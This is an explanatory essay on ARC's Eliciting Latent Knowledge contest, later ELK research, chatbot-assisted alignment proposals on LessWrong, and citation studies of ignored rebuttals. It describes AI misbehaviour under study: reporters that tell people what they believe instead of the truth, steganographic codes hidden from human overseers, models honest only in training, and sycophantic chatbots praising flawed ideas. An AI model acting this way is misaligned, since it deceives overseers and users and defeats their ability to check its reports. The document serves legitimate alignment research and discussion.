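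- The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. When a photograph covers the lens, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If people get even a few of the easy cases wrong, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Scott Alexander imagines someone asking such an AI for an important superintelligent insight. It answers that all problems are the fault of the people the questioner already dislikes.

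### Builder and breaker

ARC studied the problem by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a specific situation in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder must then either argue that the situation is impossible or propose something new. The situation doesn't have to be likely, but it must be a clear failure, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

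The report goes through several rounds of proposals and counterexamples. After the human simulator provides a counterexample to training on easy cases, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who see only the footage, and then label what really happened. Training would then penalize a reporter that simulated the fooled colleagues. The breaker responds with a better simulator that considers every trick a person could think of. It would pass the training but miss a trick that depended on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

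The builder then gives people AI assistants, trained with methods such as debate, to teach them whatever they are missing. The breaker accepts that the assistants are honest and capable, but points out that explaining a fact to people may take far more computing power than training a predictor to use it. With any reasonable amount of computing power, the predictor might still rely on things that people do not understand.

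Better data did not seem to be enough, so the builder also tried penalizing reporters for using calculations that the predictor makes late. The human simulator needs everything the camera will show, which the predictor works out last. The direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which is worked out earlier, so the penalty should favour honest reporting. The breaker countered with a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later tries to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter penalized for using late calculations could answer "yes" at that point.

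Most of the counterexamples assume that the AI and people describe the world in different terms, which the report calls an ontology mismatch. The predictor might track atoms, while people think about diamonds and thieves. Translating between the two could be more complicated than simulating a person. In that case, a penalty on complicated or slow reporters would favour a reporter that simulates a person over one that translates.

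Christiano and colleagues gave two main reasons for requiring a strategy to work in every case they could imagine. They feared a method that works on today's AI could fail soon after AI overtakes people, with little warning and no time to find another. This approach was also fast, because they could test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to program one.

### The rules and the results

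ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. An entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve ELK. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to deal with that one too. ARC also paid $11,000 to four people for ideas they had suggested before the contest, and it added the counterexamples that defeated those ideas to its list.

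Entrants could email ARC an outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether it was likely to qualify. The announcement also invited questions, "no matter how 'dumb' they are". ARC hoped the contest would prepare people to work on the problem. Jacob Hilton, one of the early winners, later led the organisation.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI ten years earlier, would have won $15,000, but he could not accept a prize because he was on ARC's board.

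The contest closed in February 2022. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize reserved for a promising idea that ARC had not considered or could break only with a new idea of its own.

ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into a small number of families and described a counterexample to each. Most entries explored approaches it had already thought of, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge. These are four of the families:

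| Idea | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the footage stays the same | The reporter varies its answers at random |
| Penalize a reporter for reading too many parts of the predictor | A few parts may be enough to show what people will believe, while the truth takes more |
| Compress the predictor's state so that the reporter cannot tell what people will believe | The most efficient compression may keep only a description of what people would believe |
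| Start with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, then improve both in small steps | The predictor may begin to represent the world in a completely new way, for which simulating people is easier than translating |

Sam Marks proposed a reporter whose answers change smoothly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and raises it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The room is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty for sudden switches would catch the human simulator, unless the predictor's internal state works like a set of sentences, in which adding the word "not" reverses the meaning. In that case, honest answers would also change suddenly.

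### A reporter that helps another AI

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task. In its list of prizewinners, ARC put 16 individuals or teams under this heading and 13 under the other five. In the most common version, the second AI sees the reporter's answers and has to guess the predictor's internal state.

Suppose the footage always shows an undisturbed diamond, but in half the cases the diamond is gone and a photograph covers the lens. The human simulator's answer is always that the diamond is there, so the second AI can only guess which kind of case it has been given and is right 50% of the time. The direct translator's answer is "no" whenever the diamond is gone, so the second AI can be right every time. Rewarding the second AI's success should therefore favour the direct translator.

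However, the reporter could help the second AI without telling people anything. It might write "The diamond is safe" when that is true and "The diamond's safe" when it is false. The second AI could learn this code in training, while people would read both sentences the same way. Ten such choices could distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) situations. Hiding a message in innocent text like this is called steganography.

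One-word answers can also carry a code when nobody can check them. Suppose the reporter answers 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Such a predictable answer conveys little information:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Twenty honest answers therefore convey about 9.4 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" equally often as a code can send 20 bits, so it is more useful to the second AI than an honest reporter. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always find a way to do this, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed for this reason.

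Some of the better entries removed the reporter's choice of words, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers. Others required its answers to be consistent, so that it could not say that the guard slept all night and also that the guard rang the alarm at two. A reporter that made up each answer separately would soon contradict itself. Avoiding contradictions while sending a code takes much more computation, possibly more than answering honestly.

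ARC's harder counterexample was a reporter that tells a complete and consistent story and uses its choice of story as a code. If people would find 1,024 stories about the vault equally believable, choosing one conveys ten bits without failing any consistency check. The stories might differ in facts unconnected with anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could forbid irrelevant questions, but when people suspect tampering, many relevant facts are uncertain too, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could then use its answer to that question, the one people care about most, as part of the code.

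ARC assumed a case in which a reporter could calculate such a code efficiently, though it said that this might be impossible in general. It awarded prizes to the entries that forced it to make this substantial extra assumption.

### How far to trust the verdicts

ARC wrote the rules, invented most of the counterexamples and judged the entries. It said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes it did not have time to correct. It encouraged people to post their own entries but did not publish them all, so outsiders cannot check most of its decisions.

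ARC warned that failing to win a prize was not "a consistent signal about the value of a proposal", since many interesting entries did not meet the condition about counterexamples. Someone who submitted several proposals could also expect only one prize. Winning did not mean that a proposal worked, because ARC had found counterexamples to the winning ideas too.

The counterexamples are arguments and could be wrong. ARC left out many details, as a mathematician might when sketching a proof, on the understanding that it could supply them if necessary. ARC said it was unsure about some of the counterexamples. For example, it did not know whether any real system could carry out the dishonest compression in the table, and it expected that in practice the best compression would work partly like direct translation.

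Even a correct counterexample may describe something that never happens. ARC said in the announcement that such situations "may or may not come up in practice", and experiments can give some idea of how common they are. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors and looked for the right answers in their internal activity. Simple probes, small programs trained to read that activity, usually found the right answer whatever the model's output. This is good news for today's models, but the breaker was worried about much more capable ones whose internal activity might be harder to translate. A proposal that ARC broke with a counterexample could still be worth using, and Christiano and colleagues expected even some of the simplest approaches to play a part in practical work.

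Many entrants had similar ideas, which is not surprising because they could all read the same report, with the same examples and hints. This also happens on forums, where people read the same popular posts. If the 16 people and teams in the largest family had each posted their idea separately, 16 sets of readers would have had to find the hidden-code problem, and some might have missed it. In the contest, one written counterexample covered them all, and because ARC was paying the prizes, it could ensure that nobody won by ignoring it.

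### ELK research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no training method that solves ELK in the worst case. In a 2026 post about automating alignment research, Anthropic lists ELK among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems with public benchmarks.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of ARC's informal argument into a theorem. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes, "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answer throughout training. The answers differ only later, when the AI sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that looks only at an AI's behaviour can guarantee that it learns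 to answer the first question. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training will answer the second question.

The theorem doesn't show how often an AI would learn the wrong question. It also doesn't rule out the approach ARC had recommended to entrants, which was to "open up the black box" and use the AI's internal structure in training. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so they set aside the ontology mismatch that made the contest's penalties fail. Within those limits the result applies widely, including to AIs that only answer questions, such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI.

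Anthropic has built something very similar to the contest's most popular idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's internal state in words. A third copy reconstructs the state from the description alone, and the first is rewarded when the reconstruction is close.

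The team checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes should break any code that depended on the exact wording, but the reconstructions became only slightly worse. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which helped the team find faulty training data.

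The simple counterexample from 2022 did not appear in a large working system, which is encouraging. But the team had first trained the describing model to write ordinary summaries. In some early experiments without that step, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code. Many of the descriptions' specific claims were also false.

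*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up posted on the Alignment Forum, tested whether this kind of training needs true descriptions. One version of the system had normal training, and another started on deliberately false summaries. The normal version recovered 70% of the variation in the model's internal state, and the other recovered 68%, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as the reward took effect.

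That supports the general worry behind ARC's counterexamples that a description can help another AI without being true. It is weaker evidence of a secret code, because the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. The experiment also used a small, fairly old model. The much larger Claude system was right about the general theme of a text 64% of the time, but about specific details only 24%.

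Other researchers start with models whose secrets they already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to hide information and then tried to recover it, partly by reading the models' internal states. This lets researchers check whether a method worked, which they could not do with an AI that knew something nobody else did.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that is open to an objection ARC published in 2022. The method trains a model under supervision of varying quality and tells it how good the supervision is each time. Users then ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Some contest entrants had similarly suggested learning from a series of better and better judges. ARC replied that an AI trained this way may behave badly when told to expect a judge better than any it met in training. It might, for example,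 treat the description of that judge as a mistake in the data. The method therefore needs tests in which the final judge is better than any earlier one.

ARC changed direction. In 2021 Christiano had put the chance of solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes ARC's next approach, which was to detect when a prediction arises for an unusual reason. Normally, the diamond's presence in the vault leads the predictor to predict that the diamond will be seen. An alarm would go off if a photograph led to that prediction instead.

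Christiano later left to work on other things, and announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC now hopes to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, and to use those explanations to predict, for instance, whether a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

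## Alignment proposals developed in conversation with chatbots

People who entered the ELK contest could email ARC an outline and perhaps hear back from someone who knew the problem well. Since 2025, many people with an idea about alignment have discussed it with a chatbot first. The chatbot replies at once, uses the field's vocabulary, helps write the idea up, and tends to respond favorably to it. After weeks of this, the writer may believe the proposal has passed careful review, even though nobody has seriously looked for its failure modes.

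### What arrives at LessWrong

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* in July 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). A colleague's table showed an average of about eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one. That seemed low to Raemon, who usually found about 30 new users waiting each morning and thought the moderators rejected more than half of them, probably more than three quarters, as "LLM slop". The 30 may include other kinds of new users, or posts left over from earlier days. At that rate, the moderators handle as many new users in a week as ARC had entries in its whole contest.

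Chatbots may have directed some of these people to LessWrong. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and every one suggested LessWrong. ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a guide written at Raemon's request, describes what typically happens in these conversations. The chatbot may choose a name for itself, often Nova, and tell the user that their special relationship has awakened it. Or the two of them may work out a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion".

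Eight months after the first count, Raemon saw far fewer reports of awakenings and more reports of machine learning experiments. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT removing parts of a neural network to see what changed, admitted having no background in the field, and described a reasonable effort to check the results. The experiment reports sounded plausible at a glance but seldom explained why the experiment would be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

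### Why a chatbot approves

Learning to predict text makes a language model very good at guessing things about a writer from small clues. Developers then train it to be a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of reply that people rate highly. They can instead reward correctness on questions with a checkable answer, such as a sum, but nobody can check a new theory of alignment that way, so the reward depends on what the rater thinks of the reply. This produces sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

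According to "So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT", the model infers from the conversation that the user hopes to be a serious researcher close to a breakthrough, and it replies as that researcher's assistant might in a film. The guide quotes a Reddit user's account of an episode that ended in a mental health facility. The user reported treating the chatbot's consciousness as a hypothesis, asking leading questions, and "kept getting" leading answers in return. The guide's explanation fits how developers train these models, but it is based on training methods and users' stories, and the guide does not measure how often chatbots praise bad ideas.

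Praise is useless as review if good and bad ideas receive it equally often. Suppose 1 in 100 proposals is sound, and a chatbot praises 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the others. Out of 10,000 proposals, it praises 95 sound ones and 8,910 flawed ones, so a praised proposal still has only about a 1.05% chance of being sound. If it praised just 10% of the flawed ones, the chance would be nearly 9%. Telling the chatbot to be "brutally honest" does not help if it then attacks everything. The guide says that a useful critic has to respond to the quality of the idea, and that AI did this badly in 2025.

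It also warns that chatbots are most reliable on the basics of a subject and least reliable near the edge of what anyone knows. A beginner who checks a chatbot's account of reinforcement learning against a textbook will find it correct, and may then trust the chatbot's opinion of a theory that appears in no textbook.

People could fool themselves before chatbots existed. One LessWrong commenter recalled believing they had solved P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, by turning hard puzzles into easy ones that turned out not to be equivalent. The commenter had to find the mistake alone, but also had no apparently knowledgeable assistant insisting that there wasn't one.

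### Asking for criticism instead

eggsyntax, the pseudonymous writer of *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), thinks a chatbot can help undo the damage if people ask it differently. The user should open a new account with a leading model that has never heard of the idea, and decide how much weight to give its verdict before seeing it. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis of "the attached project" without mentioning whose it is, because models are more likely to reassure someone who presents the work as their own. If the verdict is bad, the user should not show it to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

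Readers tried the prompt in the comments. One submitted a self-described crank essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's review was flattering, GPT-5 Thinking's was more critical after five minutes of web searching, and Claude Opus 4.1's came closest to the writer's own opinion. After trying the prompt on more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini. Another reader had a text of about 200 kilobytes, the length of a short book, that chatbots had written and rewritten and that the reader called slop. GPT-5 Pro, which had done some of the rewriting, ranked it above several well-known LessWrong essays. A differently worded prompt produced the verdict that a crank had written it.

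These are anecdotes about a few texts, and companies have since replaced all the models involved. The anecdotes suggest that the choice of model and the wording of the request can both change the verdict, which is a problem for someone who doesn't already know the right answer. If someone keeps trying prompts until one produces praise, that praise is not evidence that the proposal is sound.

Chatbots may be more useful for finding known objections. A commenter suggested asking whether there is earlier work on an idea instead of whether the idea is new, since chatbots readily call things new. The commenter also recommended asking which experts work on the problem and what each would say about the proposal. Someone proposing a new version of tool AI could learn about Gwern's economic argument against it this way in a minute, whereas an earlier author might never have come across it. Another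 LessWrong user asked a chatbot how an alignment researcher would react to a draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished".

If an idea survives the first test, eggsyntax recommends turning it into a precise prediction, publishing that prediction in advance and running an experiment that could prove it wrong. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or no experiment. Steiner would ask whether the writer knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. That seems a better standard for many alignment proposals, including the ELK entries, which ARC judged without experiments. But people can easily believe they meet it when they don't, and eggsyntax kept the stricter version partly because readers who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them.

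### What the forums allow

LessWrong's first rules on AI writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), let established users write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not use AI text. The rules also forbade the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this amounted to a ban, which the moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

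They admitted as much in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), which replaced most of those rules. Text that an AI wrote or substantially edited must now go in a block labelled with the model's name. A program scores the rest of the post, and the site automatically rejects it if the score is too high, whether the writer is new or established. The moderators also lowered the threshold. Writers may still use AI for research and light editing. Newcomers can use the labelled blocks, but a first post made up mostly of them is unlikely to be accepted.

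The moderators mainly argue that a post is a kind of testimony. If a reader asks why the writer is so confident about a claim, the writer should have an answer, and should not discover on rereading that they don't believe it. This is a sensible standard for a safety proposal, because critics need someone who can explain what it means and correct the faults they find.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates rough drafts, has Gemini turn them into prose and edits the result. Nanda worried that the rules would give several widely read posts a label that readers would take to mean "slop", and proposed letting writers declare instead that they stood by every word. A moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call," and later added that even some highly rated users had got it wrong. The moderators were happy with Nanda's own posts, which the detector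 had scored at zero.

The detector checks whether a person or an LLM wrote the text, not whether the text is true. In the same discussion, readers brought up a post on solar storms that the moderators had featured and that had been researched with an LLM's help. Someone had since shown it to an expert, who said that most of its plasma physics was wrong. A moderator conceded that it probably contained more errors than it should have, but thought its main point was still right. The new rules would not have stopped the post, since they allow research with AI as long as a person writes the text.

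Other sites have tried different approaches. SocArXiv, a social science preprint archive, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). On the Effective Altruism Forum, some people who replied to *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* argued that posts should be judged on their merits and ranked by readers' votes. One pointed out that AI had helped some people publish ideas they might otherwise never have written up. Since July 2026, the forum has automatically scanned posts and labelled them as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, without banning them.

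Strict rules burden some outsiders more than others. "So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT" advises people who write poor English to post it unedited, because readers now mind it less than a chatbot's style. It concedes that some AI-assisted manifestos probably are as different from the rest as their authors claim, but says readers will not give them the benefit of the doubt. A LessWrong user who relied on Claude to put thoughts into ordinary language compared two comments in the same discussion and found that the one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, while the one written without it had one. This evidence does not show how many sound proposals the moderators reject, but LessWrong publishes its rejected posts, so a researcher could sample them to find out.

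### Are bad proposals easier to write than to detect?

In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, alignment researchers were arguing about how well people could judge proposals written by an AI. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had suggested in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that developers could build an AI to help find better alignment methods, with people checking its work, instead of having to solve alignment once and for all. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that rewarding an AI for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer.

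A commenter illustrated the worry with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising proposals and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a promising text picked at random has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, or about one in 10³⁰. Longer study would eliminate many of the bad ones, but the commenter guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ might still look convincing after Paul Christiano had thought about them for five years. That would leave about a million billion convincing proposals for every one that works.

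Christiano replied that this argument would apply just as well to proposals written by people, however clever they were, and that counting possible texts missed what mattered. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to capable people with no conscience. If the evaluation were short, such people would find it easier to fool the reviewer than to write something good. If it were long, and equally knowledgeable critics could point out holes, he expected that it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", though this would depend on the kind of work.

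Wentworth answered that people can examine how they arrived at a proposal and trust the process as well as the result, whereas an AI might think so differently from us that it would be easier for it to invent a readable line of reasoning than to follow one. Another participant pointed to cryptography, where experts have often trusted ciphers that others later broke. Christiano said that recognizing a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. The other participant replied that most of the effort behind AES, a widely used cipher that even now nobody can prove secure, had gone into learning what attacks to look for, and that designing it had taken perhaps a tenth as much.

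Christiano's distinction fits what has happened on LessWrong. In the discussion of Raemon's 2026 post, one commenter pasted in Claude Opus 4.6's version of their own argument and called it more concise and useful. Other readers found it emptier than the original. The commenter then read it thoroughly for the first time, agreed, and said such text is "good enough at first glance" to make people forget to check it. A moderator with 30 newcomers to review can do little more than glance at each one's writing. Long evaluations can also fail, since debaters in Barnes and Christiano's trials could build false arguments whose flaw an informed opponent could not find.

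Chatbot-assisted proposals are an awkward case for both sides of the 2022 argument. Their authors are usually sincere, unlike the people with no conscience in Christiano's argument. But over a long conversation the text keeps changing until it satisfies the user, which favors claims that sound convincing to someone who may not be able to check them. An expert can often quickly recognize that the result is unsound. eggsyntax mentions rejected posts that add quantities in different units, as if someone added a level of meaning to the number of seconds since the Big Bang. The experiment reports that divided the moderators in 2026 suggest that such easy rejections are becoming less common.

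*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs than about automating conceptual work, such as arguing that a certain kind of AI would leave people alone. Many of the theories people develop with chatbots are conceptual, so a reviewer has to think of a counterexample, which takes time and expertise.

Leike doubted that people could catch every bad proposal unassisted, and hoped that AI critics would help them. He worried less about reviewers rejecting good proposals, because an AI can always write more. That reasoning holds for a company with plenty of computing power, but an outsider whose one good idea is rejected may not come back with another.

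## What other fields show about objections that go unheard

LessWrong's moderators can reject a weak proposal, but once people are using an idea, any new objection has to reach those people. It is hard to measure how often that happens across forums, podcasts and private documents. Scientific journals leave better records because researchers normally cite the papers they rely on. This makes it possible to count how often later work mentions a claim and how often it mentions the objections to it.

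The studies described here cover fields such as medicine, psychology, economics and fisheries, but not AI safety. Nearly all the papers they followed had passed peer review. Many of the objections had too, but they often had little effect. Reviewers can catch a flaw before publication, but they can't make sure readers hear about one found later.

### Rebuttals

In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn published a study of seven widely cited fisheries papers and the 24 rebuttals to them. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, later papers had cited the originals 2,982 times and the rebuttals 323 times. The average original received about 17 times as many citations a year as the average rebuttal.

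The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, adds that only 5% of the citations to the originals were critical, and that the originals were cited just as often after the rebuttals as before. Papers that did not mention a rebuttal accepted the original uncritically. Banobi and colleagues had to add an unplanned category for papers that cited a rebuttal as if it supported the original.

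A reader of the blog suggested a kinder explanation, saying that researchers in the reader's own field stop citing both a paper and its rebuttal when a good rebuttal discredits the paper. That may happen elsewhere, but citations of these seven papers did not fall.

Still, researchers can cite a paper without accepting the part that critics attacked. In *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, Branch (2013) checked this for a famous 2006 article by Boris Worm and others about the loss of species in the oceans. The article projected that all species currently fished would collapse by 2048. The press release made this the headline, and ten rebuttals followed. Branch read 664 papers that cited the article and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. Most cited the article for something else, so a raw citation count would have exaggerated how many researchers had missed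 the objections.

The papers that repeated the projection tended to come from people far from the dispute. It appeared in 28% of single-author papers but only 2% of those with ten or more authors, perhaps because a large team is more likely to include someone who knows of the controversy. Journals in distant fields such as business, religion and nutrition repeated it more often than ecology journals did. Worm and his coauthors cited their article in 55 later papers and mentioned 2048 in just one. Something similar may happen to safety proposals. The specialists who argued about the off-switch game knew its assumptions well, while people who heard about it in a TED talk probably did not.

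One conversation did more to settle the matter than ten published rebuttals. Worm and his leading critic, Hilborn, met for a radio interview and decided that a public fight was helping nobody. They gathered about 20 scientists to compile new data and found fishing at or below sustainable levels in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems. As with AI safety via debate, the people behind the original claim helped to correct it.

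Even a citation to an objection does not show that anyone took it in. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked at the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. It comes from studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, and critics have argued for decades that those studies do not show it. Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited one of three such critiques:

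| Critique | Articles that affirmed the effect | Neutral | Rejected it | Cited the critique as support for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |

About two thirds of the articles therefore cited a critique as support for the idea it attacked. This count is slightly harsh, since most of these authors mentioned the critique only while discussing how to avoid the effect in their own experiments. Letrud and Hernes also point out that readers convinced by the critiques would have little reason to write about the Hawthorne effect. These readers could even be the majority, but a newcomer to the literature would not know they existed.

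### Failed replications

A replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to check its result, is often harder to dismiss than a rebuttal.

*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that a large project published in 2015 had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could easily have been chance. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original also cited the replication. Part of the reason may be that search engines rank heavily cited papers higher, according to *Methods*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study. A new replication therefore appears well below the study it contradicts in search results.

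Economists seem to behave much the same way. Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, began with 204 economics studies, each the subject of one replication. In 111 cases, the replicators concluded that the original was wrong. Coupé and Reed matched as many of the originals as they could with studies that nobody had tried to replicate and that had gained citations at nearly the same rate. They found no sign that a negative replication reduced a study's citations over the next three to five years.

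Replicated studies gained between 0.5 and 2 extra citations a year, whatever the replication found. This suggests that people were reading the replications, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2022 revision, however, Coupé and Reed were less confident that the replications had caused the increase. Some researchers may have read a negative replication and found it unconvincing. Others may cite a study because it is the standard reference on a subject, without thinking much about whether it is true.

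The largest study of failed replications is more encouraging. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after they failed to replicate. They estimated that the average fell from about 24 citations a year to 21, a drop of 14%, and that the gap widened over time. They also calculated that their method needed about 100 failed replications to detect such an effect reliably. Von Hippel's 98 articles included successes as well as failures, so that study may have been too small to detect the decline.

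Clark and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as new methods that made the old papers look dated. If their estimate is right, psychologists respond to failed replications, but slowly and not by much. A proposal's users could likewise take several years to take an objection into account, and people who expect powerful AI within two or three years may not have that long.

Some researchers cite a study knowing that later work disputes it. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes an analysis of papers with findings that new experiments had contradicted. Most later articles that cited these papers ignored the contradiction. Of those that acknowledged it, only half gave any argument or evidence to defend the original finding.

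### Retractions

Journals can also retract a paper, declaring that nobody should rely on it. This is the strongest objection science has, and it usually works better than a rebuttal or a failed replication. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number from the same journals and years. The retracted papers averaged 4.85 citations a year before retraction and 1.93 after, while the average for the other papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73.

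Researchers can keep citing a paper long after it is retracted. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine received 642 citations in the 12 years before the journal fully retracted it in 2010, and 867 in the 12 years after. Many authors who cite a retracted paper may not have checked its status since they first read it.

A 2026 preprint found an even weaker effect in a narrower set of papers. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that the researchers raised concerns with journals in 2019 about 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition scientist, then followed the papers. The journals retracted 23, published formal expressions of concern about 38, attached other notices to 41 and did nothing about 70. Citations to the flagged and unflagged papers rose and fell in much the same way. The notices appeared an average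 of five years after publication, by which time other researchers had probably used the results in their own work.

Jodi Schneider, who studies how scientists use retracted work, doubted that the result would apply more widely. The comparison may also understate the effect of the retractions. If they made researchers suspicious of all that scientist's work, citations to the unflagged papers would have fallen too, and the two groups would still look alike.

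Retraction has an advantage over forum comments because a journal can attach the notice to the paper itself and databases can copy it. A LessWrong author can add a correction to the top of a post, where returning readers will see it. But nobody can retract a proposal made on a podcast, or one that thousands of people remember only as a sentence.

### How citation can turn a guess into a fact

These studies follow what happens after someone objects to a particular paper. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, instead traced a single claim through a whole literature. Many specialists believed that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens muscles, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this belief and mapped the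 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. Four supported the claim and came from the same laboratory, while six contradicted or weakened it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence, or about 50 each, and the other six received about two each. Other researchers left out the six, though no one had shown that they were wrong. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, and that laboratory never cited one of the two again.

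Review articles made the imbalance worse. A review summarizes earlier research, and scientists often cite one instead of the experiments. If paper A cites review B, which cites experiment C, a chain of citations connects A to C. Greenberg counted about 220,000 such chains in support of the claim, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. None of the four reported new data on the claim. A reader could have found dozens of papers that agreed without noticing how little evidence they all relied on.

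Later papers also presented some guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations supporting statements about this timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss it. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications, eight of which repeated distortions of this kind, sometimes to justify the request for money.

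Greenberg studied how people came to believe the claim, not whether it was true. The study also covered only one claim, which may be an extreme case. *Selective citation in scientific literature* examined research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that papers reporting harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that found none. This bias is far smaller than the one Greenberg found, and a reader of that literature would probably come across both sides.

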